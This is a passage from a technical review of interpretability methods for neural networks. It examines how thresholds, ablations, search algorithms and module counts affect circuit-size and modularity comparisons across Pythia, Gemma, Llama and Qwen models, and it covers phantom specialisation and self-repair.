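The coefficient *λ* describes how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the error tolerance ε decreases. The volume of acceptable settings is roughly proportional to ε to the power of *λ*, so specifying one of them takes about *λ* log₂(1/ε) bits. In a model with two parameters and a tolerance of 1/1,024, *λ* is 1 if both parameters affect the error in the ordinary way, and the description takes about 10 bits. If one parameter has no effect, *λ* is 0.5 and the description takes about 5 bits. Many combinations of weights in a neural network can change with little effect, so its coefficient can be far below half the number of parameters, which is the value for a model without such redundancy.

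The team compared estimates of this coefficient with a practical test of compression on Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This allowance is generous, because a rise of 0.5 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39 per cent. Other allowances gave similar patterns.

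For each model, the precision needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models therefore became harder to compress as they learned. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, including all those after step 90,000, which the team excluded because training seemed to become unstable. The coefficient also rises steadily during training in most of the models, so any other quantity that does the same would correlate with it. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results, and when the team removed attention heads at random, the curves were too jagged to use.

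Description length avoids several problems with circuits because measuring it doesn't require a task, a corrupted version of each input or a search for edges. But it can't show whether a network divides its work among specialised parts. A network with separate parts for grammar and arithmetic could take as many bits to describe as one that uses the same parts for both.

It doesn't yet give a reliable comparison across sizes either. Each line follows a single model through training, so a good fit shows only that the two measures agree within that model. To estimate the coefficient, Urdshals and colleagues had to use a step size more than 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, and fewer steps for models with at least a billion parameters. They warn that such settings affect the estimates and that the true values for large transformers are unknown.

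## How thresholds change the answer

Circuit size and clustering scores also depend on cut-offs that researchers choose: how weak an edge can be before it drops out of the graph, how faithful a circuit must be, how many neurons count as important and how many modules to look for. Because a comparison of sizes is about the order of the models, a cut-off does real harm if a different value would change that order, but little if it would move every model's score by about the same amount.

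### Cut-offs on edge weight

The six-neuron toy network has four weights of 1, four weights of 0.1 and a Q of 0.41. Dropping every edge below 0.2 leaves only the edges inside the two columns. This raises Q to 0.50, the highest possible value for two groups, and lowers the n-cut from 0.18 to 0, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

A fixed cut-off also favours networks with smaller weights. Halving every weight in the toy network, to 0.5 and 0.05, leaves Q at 0.41 if there is no cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.08, the original keeps all its edges and still scores 0.41, but the halved copy loses its cross edges and scores 0.50.

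Weights are usually smaller in wider networks, so this matters for comparisons across sizes. Take two invented perceptrons, one with layers of 256 neurons and one with layers of 1,024. In each, the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√width, a common way to set starting weights. The table gives the number of connections that an average neuron in a middle layer keeps under four rules:

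| Rule | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights above 0.1 | 56 | 3 |
| Keep the strongest 10 per cent | 51 | 205 |
| Keep an average of 50 per neuron | 50 | 50 |
| Keep everything | 512 | 2,048 |

The 1/√*d* rule for random graphs implies that chance alone would give the wider network a much higher Q than the narrower one with the absolute cut-off, and a lower Q with the fixed-share cut-off. The two cut-offs could easily rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

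Keeping the same number of connections per neuron removes this difference but creates a smaller one. This method keeps 10 per cent of the narrow network's weights but only 2.4 per cent of the wide network's, so it compares ordinary strong weights in the narrow network with extreme weights in the wide one.

Keeping a fixed share of the edges is reasonable when the network's layout doesn't change. *Router Prior Bias* keeps the strongest 10 per cent of the edges between experts before running Louvain, mainly to compare a model's communities before and after further training.

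### Lessons from brain networks

Neuroscientists face the same problem, because a brain scan can give every pair of regions some connection strength. In *Resolving Structure in Human Brain Organization* (2013), Lohse, Bassett and colleagues tested alternatives to a single cut-off. They used six scans of the nerve-fibre tracts linking 998 brain regions. They also used activity scans of 58 people, half of them with schizophrenia, in which the links were correlations between 90 regions. In addition, they built artificial networks with known structure.

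Keeping every edge doesn't avoid the problem, because weighted Q still depends mostly on the strongest edges. In one experiment, the team randomly rewired each network's connections, starting with either the weakest or the strongest. Rewiring a large share of the weakest edges in the fibre networks hardly changed Q, but rewiring even a few of the strongest lowered it drastically. If a larger neural network has a few unusually large weights, they could largely determine its score.

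Soft thresholding makes this emphasis adjustable. It scales the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and raises each one to a power:

*A_ij → A_ij^r*

At *r* = 1 the graph is unchanged. At *r* = 0 every existing edge has the same weight, and as *r* grows, the weaker edges gradually lose weight relative to the stronger ones. No edge is removed for falling just below a threshold, whereas a hard cut-off of 0.2 removes an edge of weight 0.19 and keeps one of 0.21. In the toy network, the two columns have a Q of 0 at *r* = 0, 0.26 at *r* = 0.5, 0.41 at *r* = 1 and 0.49 at *r* = 2.

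Lohse and colleagues plotted Q against *r* for each network. In the activity networks, where every region is linked to every other, Q started at 0, rose to a peak and fell back towards 0 at very high *r*. It fell because the single strongest edge eventually held nearly all the weight, which left nothing to divide into groups. Different networks peaked at different values of *r*, so the usual score, taken at *r* = 1, falls at a different point on each network's curve.

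Some studies of neural networks already use a soft threshold without calling it one. Hod and colleagues square the correlations between neurons, and Golechha and colleagues square the weights. Both are equivalent to setting *r* to 2. Squared weights will usually give higher modularity scores than plain ones, as they do in the toy example.

Soft thresholding is useful for comparisons across sizes because multiplying every weight by a constant doesn't change the curve. The halved toy and the original would get the same score at every *r*. The method doesn't correct for the number of nodes or connections, so it still needs matched shuffles. In an unpruned perceptron, the score at *r* = 0 depends only on the layout, so it shows how much of Q is present without any influence from the weights.

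Windowed thresholding separates weak edges from strong ones. It keeps only the edges in one band of weights, such as the weakest quarter, and gives them all a weight of 1. Repeating this for each band produces a series of graphs with the same number of edges. In one of the artificial networks, the weakest 60 per cent of connections were random, while the strong ones formed perfectly separate groups. A single Q would not show that difference. The fibre networks were more modular than random graphs in every band, and most modular among their strongest connections.

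The method also revealed differences between people with and without schizophrenia that appeared only in particular bands of connection weight. These findings call for caution, because testing many thresholds increases the chance of a false positive. Lohse and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss studies that repeat a test at several hard thresholds.

### The faithfulness target

For circuits, the most important threshold is the faithfulness a circuit must reach. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of the same web text, in the same order, and compared them. One copy received ordinary training. The other received adversarial training, in which half of the training signal came from text whose token embeddings were slightly changed to hurt the model's predictions as much as possible. Adversarial training made the model much harder to disrupt. A strong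 attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

Both models remained almost perfect at the name task, with accuracies of 99.6 per cent for the standard model and 99.4 per cent for the adversarially trained one. A difference in skill therefore can't explain a difference in circuit size. Elimadi scored the edges with EAP-IG and measured faithfulness on a series of circuits, each about twice as large as the last. These are the smallest circuits tested that reached each target:

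| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A researcher who used only one target could conclude that the standard model had a circuit half the size of the other model's, the same size or eight times the size. The full curves show how this happens:

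| Edges kept | Standard model's faithfulness | Adversarially trained model's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a slightly higher target requires a far larger circuit. At 1,000 edges, the two models differ by only 4 percentage points of faithfulness, but a 90 per cent target falls between their scores and so produces a fourfold difference in circuit size.

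The size of the difference is also uncertain because the tested circuit sizes are so far apart. A result of 4,000 means the threshold is actually reached between 2,000 and 4,000 edges. The real ratio at 90 per cent could be from about 2 to 8.

The result at 95 per cent also depends on Elimadi's choice to count the first circuit that reaches the target. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 with 4,000. If it also had to stay above the target as more edges were added back, it would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

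The adversarially trained model's advantage at high targets persisted in further tests. Elimadi trained six adversarial versions of different strengths, four of which passed a check that their resistance to attack was genuine. All four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90 per cent and 2,000 at 95 per cent. In a second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90 per cent and 8,000 at 95 per cent, while the adversarially trained one needed 1,000 and 2,000. But at 70 per cent the standard model in this pair needed 1,000 edges and the adversarially trained one needed 512, the reverse of the original result.

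Elimadi argues that a subgraph with less than 85 per cent faithfulness doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit. This is sensible, and the reversal at 70 per cent supports it. But the 85 per cent cutoff is itself a choice, and a researcher who accepts it still has to choose between higher targets that give very different ratios.

Reducing each curve to a single number still leaves the answer dependent on the scale chosen for the number of edges. Elimadi also measured the area under each curve, with edges on a logarithmic scale. The standard model scored higher, at 0.87 against 0.60, because this scale gives as much weight to the step from 256 to 512 edges as to the step from 8,000 to 16,000.

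The adversarially trained model was simpler by another measure, the number of active features. Elimadi measured this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On the name task, 1,196 features were active in the adversarially trained model and 1,612 in the standard one. The adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit only at strict targets, so a model with fewer active features doesn't necessarily have a smaller circuit.

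The study is a single-author preprint that covers only one size of model, so it can't show how circuits change with size. The two models performed equally well only on the name task. Elimadi ran one circuit search per model on 200 prompts and didn't measure how much the results vary between prompt samples or repeated training runs. But if changing the target can reverse which of two models with the same layout has the smaller circuit, it could do the same for a small model and a large one. A trend across sizes at a single target is therefore weak evidence.

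### The choice of ablation

Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. A component whose output hardly varies between prompts may have to stay in the circuit when the replacement is zero, but not when it is an average or a value from a corrupted prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) gave their paper on this kind of problem the title *Transformer circuit evaluation metrics are not robust*, and Li and Subramani cite it as evidence that standard metrics can be fragile. Their own results show which conclusions survive a change of ablation. They measured how much more a task suffers from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of another task's circuit, using zeros and then averages:

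| Model | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.9 points | 29.3 points |
| Gemma-2-2B Instruct | 34.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.7 | 36.3 |

These figures are for neurons chosen by relevance patching, a gradient-based method that Li and Subramani used alongside EAP-IG. Every gap is large with either ablation, so the finding still holds that neuron circuits are fairly specific to their tasks. The order of the models is less certain, since Llama-3.2-3B Instruct is 10 points ahead of Gemma-2-2B with zero ablation but slightly behind with mean ablation. With neurons chosen by EAP-IG, all five models kept the same order, although the differences between most of them shrank.

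### The unit and the share selected

Many circuit studies rank the parts of a model by importance and keep a fixed share, rather than setting a faithfulness target. Li and Subramani selected the top-scoring units, usually the top 10 per cent, for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these selections.

The circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models under EAP-IG, the overlap between any two tasks' circuits (units in both circuits divided by units in either) was between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for evaluating true-or-false expressions and for the name task were identical. When the units were single neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in any of the five models, except between the circuits for two sets of science questions from the same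 benchmark, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

Much of the overlap in Gemma follows from the component counts. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10 per cent is about 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of these are MLP blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks drawn at random from the same 26 would have an overlap of about 0.86. The main finding is that MLP blocks rank above almost all heads on every task, which forces the circuits to overlap whether or not the tasks use a common method.

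The share of components selected for each circuit can also create or remove a difference between models. Overlap here means the percentage of components in either of two tasks' circuits that are in both. At a selected share of 10 per cent, the average overlap between tasks was 83 and 88 per cent in the two Gemma models, and 45 to 49 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models. At 30 per cent, it was between 53 and 62 per cent in all five models. The Gemma models are the smallest of the five, so a researcher who looked only at 10 per cent might have reported that overlap falls as models get larger.

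The threshold can even change which kind of component makes up most of a circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for the easier science questions consists entirely of MLP blocks at the 1 per cent threshold. Attention heads make up 66 per cent of the circuit at the 10 per cent threshold and 88 per cent at the 30 per cent threshold. The model has only 28 MLP blocks, so a larger circuit has to include more heads.

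Larger selections also made neurons look less specialised. With EAP-IG, the average gap between the effect of losing a task's own neurons and that of losing another task's fell from 29.4 points with 10 per cent selected to 18.1 points with 30 per cent. The larger selections probably began to include neurons that matter to many tasks or to hardly any.

Requiring a unit to be selected for at least half of the prompts matters most for neurons. Under this requirement, the neurons in a task's circuit made up only 3.9 per cent of those selected for a typical prompt, compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and blocks. Raising the threshold from half of the prompts to three-quarters made the neuron circuits 5 to 10 times smaller, so their size depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses.

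A fixed share also largely sets a circuit's size in advance, at about 24 components in Gemma-2-2B and 119 in Qwen3-4B. Using a different unit can change that size while the other measurements stay about the same. Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. These circuits were about as important and as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits, but had an average of 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons, so neither number is the circuit's "true" size.

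The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. With heads and blocks as the units, the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If a study used EAP-IG for its small models and relevance patching for its large ones, a difference caused by the change of method could easily look like an effect of model size.

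### The number of modules

Many clustering methods need the number of groups, *K*, as an input. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* how *K* affects the description of a model. They ran a varied set of texts through three Qwen2.5 models and divided the neurons and texts into *K* paired groups, so that each group of neurons was especially active on its own group of texts. Their algorithm, IterD, moves neurons and texts between groups one at a time to raise a score that rewards strong activity inside the groups and penalises very uneven group sizes.

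In the 3-billion-parameter model, the algorithm found a large module for algorithmic programming when *K* was 10. When *K* was 20, this module split into more specialised ones, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and system programming. A general writing module split into modules for creative, formal and professional writing. The names come from language-model summaries of texts that strongly activated each module.

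Yu and colleagues see this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions. That may be right, but the method puts every neuron in exactly one module and always returns the number of modules requested, so asking for 20 instead of 10 forces it to split some of them. The interpretable names suggest that the splits aren't arbitrary. A stronger test would be to count how many neurons from the large programming module ended up in the smaller ones and compare that with the overlap between two runs at the same *K*. Either way, a claim that a larger model has a separate debugging module means little unless the researchers used the same *K* for the smaller model.

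The average activity of neurons on their own module's texts, which Yu and colleagues call activation modularity, rises with *K* in all three models. The algorithm also affects how the models rank:

| Algorithm | *K* | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| IterD | 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| IterD | 20 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Spectral clustering | 5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
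| Spectral clustering | 10 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Spectral clustering | 20 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The 3-billion-parameter model scores highest at every *K* with IterD and lowest at every *K* with spectral clustering. Each algorithm ranks the models consistently, so changing *K* from 5 to 20 with only one algorithm would not have revealed this disagreement. IterD reaches higher values in every case, so its result is probably more reliable, but neither algorithm shows a steady trend with model size.

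The full score that IterD maximises rises with model size (31.4, 56.9 and 64.6 for the three models at *K* = 5), but this is not evidence that larger models are more modular. One factor in the score is the number of neurons times the number of texts in each module, averaged over modules, which is automatically larger in a model with more neurons.

An outside test can help in choosing *K*. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activity of each module. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier's accuracy rose from 60 per cent with 5 modules to 75 per cent with 10 and 82 per cent with 15, but did not change with 20. Accuracy for the other two models also levelled off at about 15 modules. Additional modules may still be real, but they did not improve the classifier's accuracy.

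### A reporting protocol

Researchers can't avoid thresholds, but they can show how much their conclusions depend on them. A comparison across model sizes should include the following:

1. **Whole curves.** For circuits, this means the faithfulness of every circuit tested in every model. For clustering, it means the gap between Q and its average for matched shuffles, plotted against the share of edges kept or the power *r*. Readers can then apply their own cut-off. If the curve crosses an important target between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, the researcher should test more sizes in that range.

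2. **A main setting chosen in advance.** Elimadi chose between two ways of scoring edges before looking at which model had the smaller circuit. This makes it harder to pick, even unintentionally, the setting with the most striking result. If a threshold has to differ between models, as when researchers tune ACDC's τ for each one, they should also give the faithfulness of each resulting circuit.

3. **Sweeps of the other settings.** A circuit study might use targets from 80 to 95 per cent, two kinds of ablation and two search methods. A study that selects neurons should vary the share by at least a factor of ten, as Han and colleagues did. A clustering study should vary the number of modules and try a second algorithm.

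4. **Several seeds.** Researchers should repeat the analysis with different training runs, different samples of prompts and, for clustering, different starting points, and check that the gap between sizes exceeds the gaps between runs. The Pythia family has enough training runs for this only up to 410 million parameters.

5. **A check on the ranking.** At each setting, the researcher lists the models in order of their scores and reports how often the order stays the same. In Elimadi's main comparison, the adversarially trained model has the smaller circuit at two of the five targets, ties at two and has the larger circuit at one. The results support the claim that its circuit is smaller at targets of 90 per cent and above, but not that it is smaller in general. When the order changes with the algorithm, as it does for the Qwen2.5 models, the data don't support any ranking by size until there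 is an independent reason to trust one algorithm over the other.

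## Circuits in small and large language models

Two studies have compared circuits across the Pythia family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that circuits in larger models contain more nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a preprint, found that they contain a smaller share of the model's edges. Both can be true because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

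### More nodes

The node counts come from four tasks: the name task, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he". At every saved checkpoint of the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the team scored edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They also tested how well the two largest Pythia models did the tasks, but didn't look for circuits in them because that would have taken too much computation.

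They then averaged each model's node count over all its checkpoints and compared the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both the name task and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

This range includes only six Pythia models. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the Greater-Than correlation does. The averages also include early checkpoints at which the models couldn't yet do the tasks, although these are only about a tenth of the total.

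A more basic problem is that larger models have more parts that a circuit could include. The number of attention heads and MLP blocks rises from 54 in Pythia-70M to 1,056 in Pythia-2.8B, and across the six models it has a correlation of about 0.90 with parameter count. If circuits always contained a tenth of a model's parts, their size would have the same correlation with parameter count. The published correlations could therefore reflect only the number of parts available.

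### A smaller share of edges

In the copying task used in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the original five again. It should answer with the target. The team used ACDC to find circuits in five models, and repeated the search with subject–verb agreement prompts. The edge counts for copying and the shares for agreement follow from the published figures:

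| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Possible edges | Share kept, copying | Edges kept, copying | Share kept, agreement | Edges kept, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 | 2.3% | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 | 0.9% | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 | 0.2% | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 | 1.5% | 151 |
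| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 | 0.5% | 386 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share of edges kept for copying falls elevenfold, while the number kept rises more than fivefold. For agreement, the share falls about fivefold and the number rises thirteenfold.

These figures and the node correlations support the same broad picture, but they measure different things. One study counted nodes and the other counted edges, and they used different search algorithms. Both included subject–verb agreement, but with different prompts. One study fixed the performance a circuit had to reach, while the other fixed how much damage removing an edge could do. Each trend also rests on five or six models from a single family.

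### Why Pythia-1B breaks the pattern

The copying circuit in Pythia-1B contains 9.1 per cent of the model's edges, about twice the share in Pythia-410M. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to the models' layouts. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only 16 layers of 8 heads each, so its graph has an eighth as many edges.

If the share of edges kept depends on the size of the graph, models with graphs of similar size should keep similar shares, whatever their parameter counts. Pythia-1B has six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, but their graphs are similar in size, with 10,009 and 11,467 edges respectively. For copying, Pythia-1B keeps 9.1 per cent of its edges and Pythia-160M keeps 12.3 per cent. This difference of 3.2 percentage points is small next to the gap of nearly thirty points across the whole Pythia family.

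At every model size, the copying circuit keeps between 5.5 and 9 edges for each component (head or MLP block) in the model. The number of possible edges per component rises from about 25 in Pythia-70M to about 198 in Pythia-1.4B, so the share of edges kept falls as the models grow. If every circuit kept exactly seven edges per component, the share would fall from 29 to 3.5 per cent, which is close to the measured fall.

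This is an inference from five models, which are too few, according to the study, to separate the effects of size, layout and skill. The agreement results support only part of it. Pythia-1B again keeps a much larger share of its edges than Pythia-410M. But the number of edges per component varies threefold, and the number of edges kept rises steadily with parameter count, even from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, whose graph is much smaller.

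Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical graphs, so comparing them should avoid this problem. However, the results differ by task. The larger model keeps fewer edges for copying (about 2,260 against 3,550) but almost three times as many for agreement (386 against 133).

### The search also changes with size

The difference in size between those two models' copying circuits may come from ACDC's threshold, τ. The team tried 11 values for each model and chose one that gave a reasonable balance between circuit size and faithfulness. The value for Pythia-1.4B was one step looser than the one for Pythia-410M. Moving one step typically changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between these two circuits. The larger model's circuit was also less faithful, giving the right word 88 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the smaller model's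 circuit.

The choice of algorithm has an even larger effect. The team also used EAP-IG to build copying circuits, each with as many edges as the ACDC circuit for the same model. The accuracy of these circuits fell from 24 per cent in Pythia-70M to 2 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. To reach half of the intact model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in the smallest model and five times as many in the largest. With EAP-IG, the number of edges in the circuit therefore grows about eighteenfold between those two models, compared with five- or sixfold with ACDC.

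The node correlations rely on EAP-IG, so part of the apparent growth in nodes could come from the search getting worse in larger models. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two studies selected edges differently and used different tasks. Repeating the node counts with ACDC on even one task would help determine how large it is.

### MLP blocks that appear in every circuit

Circuits also grow with the model because some components appear in them whatever the task. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the pronoun and agreement tasks depend mostly on MLP blocks and little on attention. Li and Subramani found that nearly all the top-ranked components in Gemma's circuits were MLP blocks on every task. Pythia has one MLP block per layer, so a circuit that included all of them would have 6 MLP nodes in Pythia-70M and 32 in Pythia-2.8B, not counting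 attention heads.

This shared backbone can also distort comparisons between tasks. Suppose two tasks each use every MLP block and ten heads that the other doesn't. In Pythia-70M, the circuits would share 6 of their 26 combined components, or 23 per cent. In Pythia-2.8B, they would share 32 of 52, or 62 per cent. The larger model would look much less specialised, even though each task had ten heads to itself in both models. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the overlap of heads and MLP blocks separately, or by removing the components that every task uses before comparing circuits.

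A block can appear in every circuit without storing anything specific to the tasks. In the preprint *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a component can look important because it gathers and amplifies signals from other components. To find where a skill is stored, they start with a base model and a copy trained further to follow instructions. They put the trained weights of one attention head or neuron into the base model and measure how far the base model's internal state moves towards that of the trained copy. The components that passed this test tended to be in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed the result. A similar test could show whether the MLP backbone stores part of a skill or only passes information along, at least for skills gained through further training.

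### The same steps with different heads

A larger circuit doesn't have to use a more complicated method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that Pythia models do the name task in the same three main steps at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. First, some heads detect the repeated name. Others then use that information to steer attention away from it. Finally, name movers copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

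To test each step, the team disabled the heads responsible for it and divided the effect by the effect of disabling every component that could have contributed. This ratio was usually above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The circuits differed somewhat between model sizes. For example, the circuits in larger models included heads that specialise in spotting duplicate words, but the one in Pythia-160M didn't.

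The heads that carry out these steps can change during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task the same way. In larger models, the set of nodes in a circuit generally changed less between checkpoints. These findings come from simple tasks that small models can do, and the team cautions that harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods.

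### Phantom specialisation

If different components can carry out the same method, two circuits can look different but work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this phantom specialisation. The team divided the words for the copying task into four bands by frequency and added a mixed set. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts from each set in each of the five models, which produced 75 circuits.

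Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits found with different samples from the same band. In Pythia-70M, the overlap (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either) was 0.76 between bands and 0.80 within a band. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within a band. Almost all the disagreement between bands in the larger model would therefore have appeared if the team had rerun the search with a different sample from the same band.

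In these five models, the overlap between repeated searches for a single task fell by half. The same fall between two different tasks could therefore reflect an unstable search rather than growing specialisation. A study claiming that tasks overlap less in larger models would need to report the overlap between repeated searches at every model size as a baseline.

To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, the team used transfer tests. They started with the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words, then added the edges that appeared for only one set. They compared the gain in accuracy on that set with the average gain on the others:

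*transfer efficiency = average gain on the other sets / gain on the original set*

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the added edges help equally with all words, and a value near 0 means they help only with the words used to find them. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the set of words used to find them and by 73.3 points on the other sets, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point.

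The table shows why circuits in larger models can look more specialised than they are:

| Model | Edges shared by all five sets | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 0.97 |

The share of common edges falls as the models grow, but the other edges become, if anything, more interchangeable. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appear for at least three of the five sets recover 99 per cent or more of the missing accuracy. Including the edges that appear for only one set then adds almost no accuracy.

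The evidence that transfer efficiency rises with model size is weaker than the evidence that it is high. When the team replaced the excluded activations with averages instead of values from a corrupted prompt, transfer efficiency was 0.87 in Pythia-70M and only 0.66 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference between the gains was not statistically significant in any model, but the upward trend disappeared. With this ablation, the common edges alone also had almost no effect in the three largest models, which makes the test harder to interpret.

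The circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are larger and tend to contain the edges of the common-word circuits, so they may include connections that matter only when the task is slightly harder. On the agreement task, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

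A more direct test supports the view that the models copy all words in the same way. The team took the residual stream at the end of one prompt and inserted it into the model as it processed another. Every model above 70 million parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The method can also detect specialisation. As a positive control, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The average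 transfer efficiency was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This makes it unlikely that the transfer tests would miss a complete separation of methods, but they could still miss a subtler one in a model trained on ordinary text. The study didn't test for specialisation between token positions or between features within a single head or MLP block.

Keeping extra edges when testing a circuit also has a bigger effect in larger models. Many studies keep every outgoing edge from each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. Doing this with the common edges raised their accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. A study that tests circuits this way could conclude that a large model needs very few edges when much of the accuracy comes from the rejected ones.

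When the team removed any one of the 75 circuits and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The alternative circuits did not make up for the loss, so they must depend on some of the same connections.

### Backup heads

Models have backups for individual attention heads. For example, Wang and colleagues disabled the usual name movers in GPT-2 and discovered backup name movers in later layers.

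These heads may do more than back up the name movers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that, on a wider range of text, they sometimes copy names even when every other head is working. They also start copying names when they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both kinds of head respond to the same signal, but the name movers come earlier and usually remove it.

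Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of ablating it. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Some of this happens without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains has a slightly larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ablation raises this scaling by 2 per cent. The loss of 0.5 becomes 0.51, but the existing logit gains 0.3, so the net loss is only 0.21. By a rough estimate, this rescaling can restore about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

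Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, on ordinary text as well as on special tasks. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model did better after a head was ablated. Self-repair is therefore common at many sizes, but the results are too uneven to show whether it gets stronger or weaker as models grow.

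### Repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a preprint by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), makes a more controlled comparison across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It uses the name task to identify retrieval heads, whose attention picks out the right name or links the two mentions of the repeated name. The number of these heads ranged from 27 in Pythia-1B to 389 in Pythia-12B, but they made up 20% to 30% of all heads in every model. Here too, the number seems to rise with the total number of heads.

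Removing the same number of heads from each model would have caused very different amounts of damage. The team instead chose the heads so that their removal would take away about 0.8 logits of direct support for the right answer in each model. They then accounted for what reached the output:

*H = D − R − B − N*

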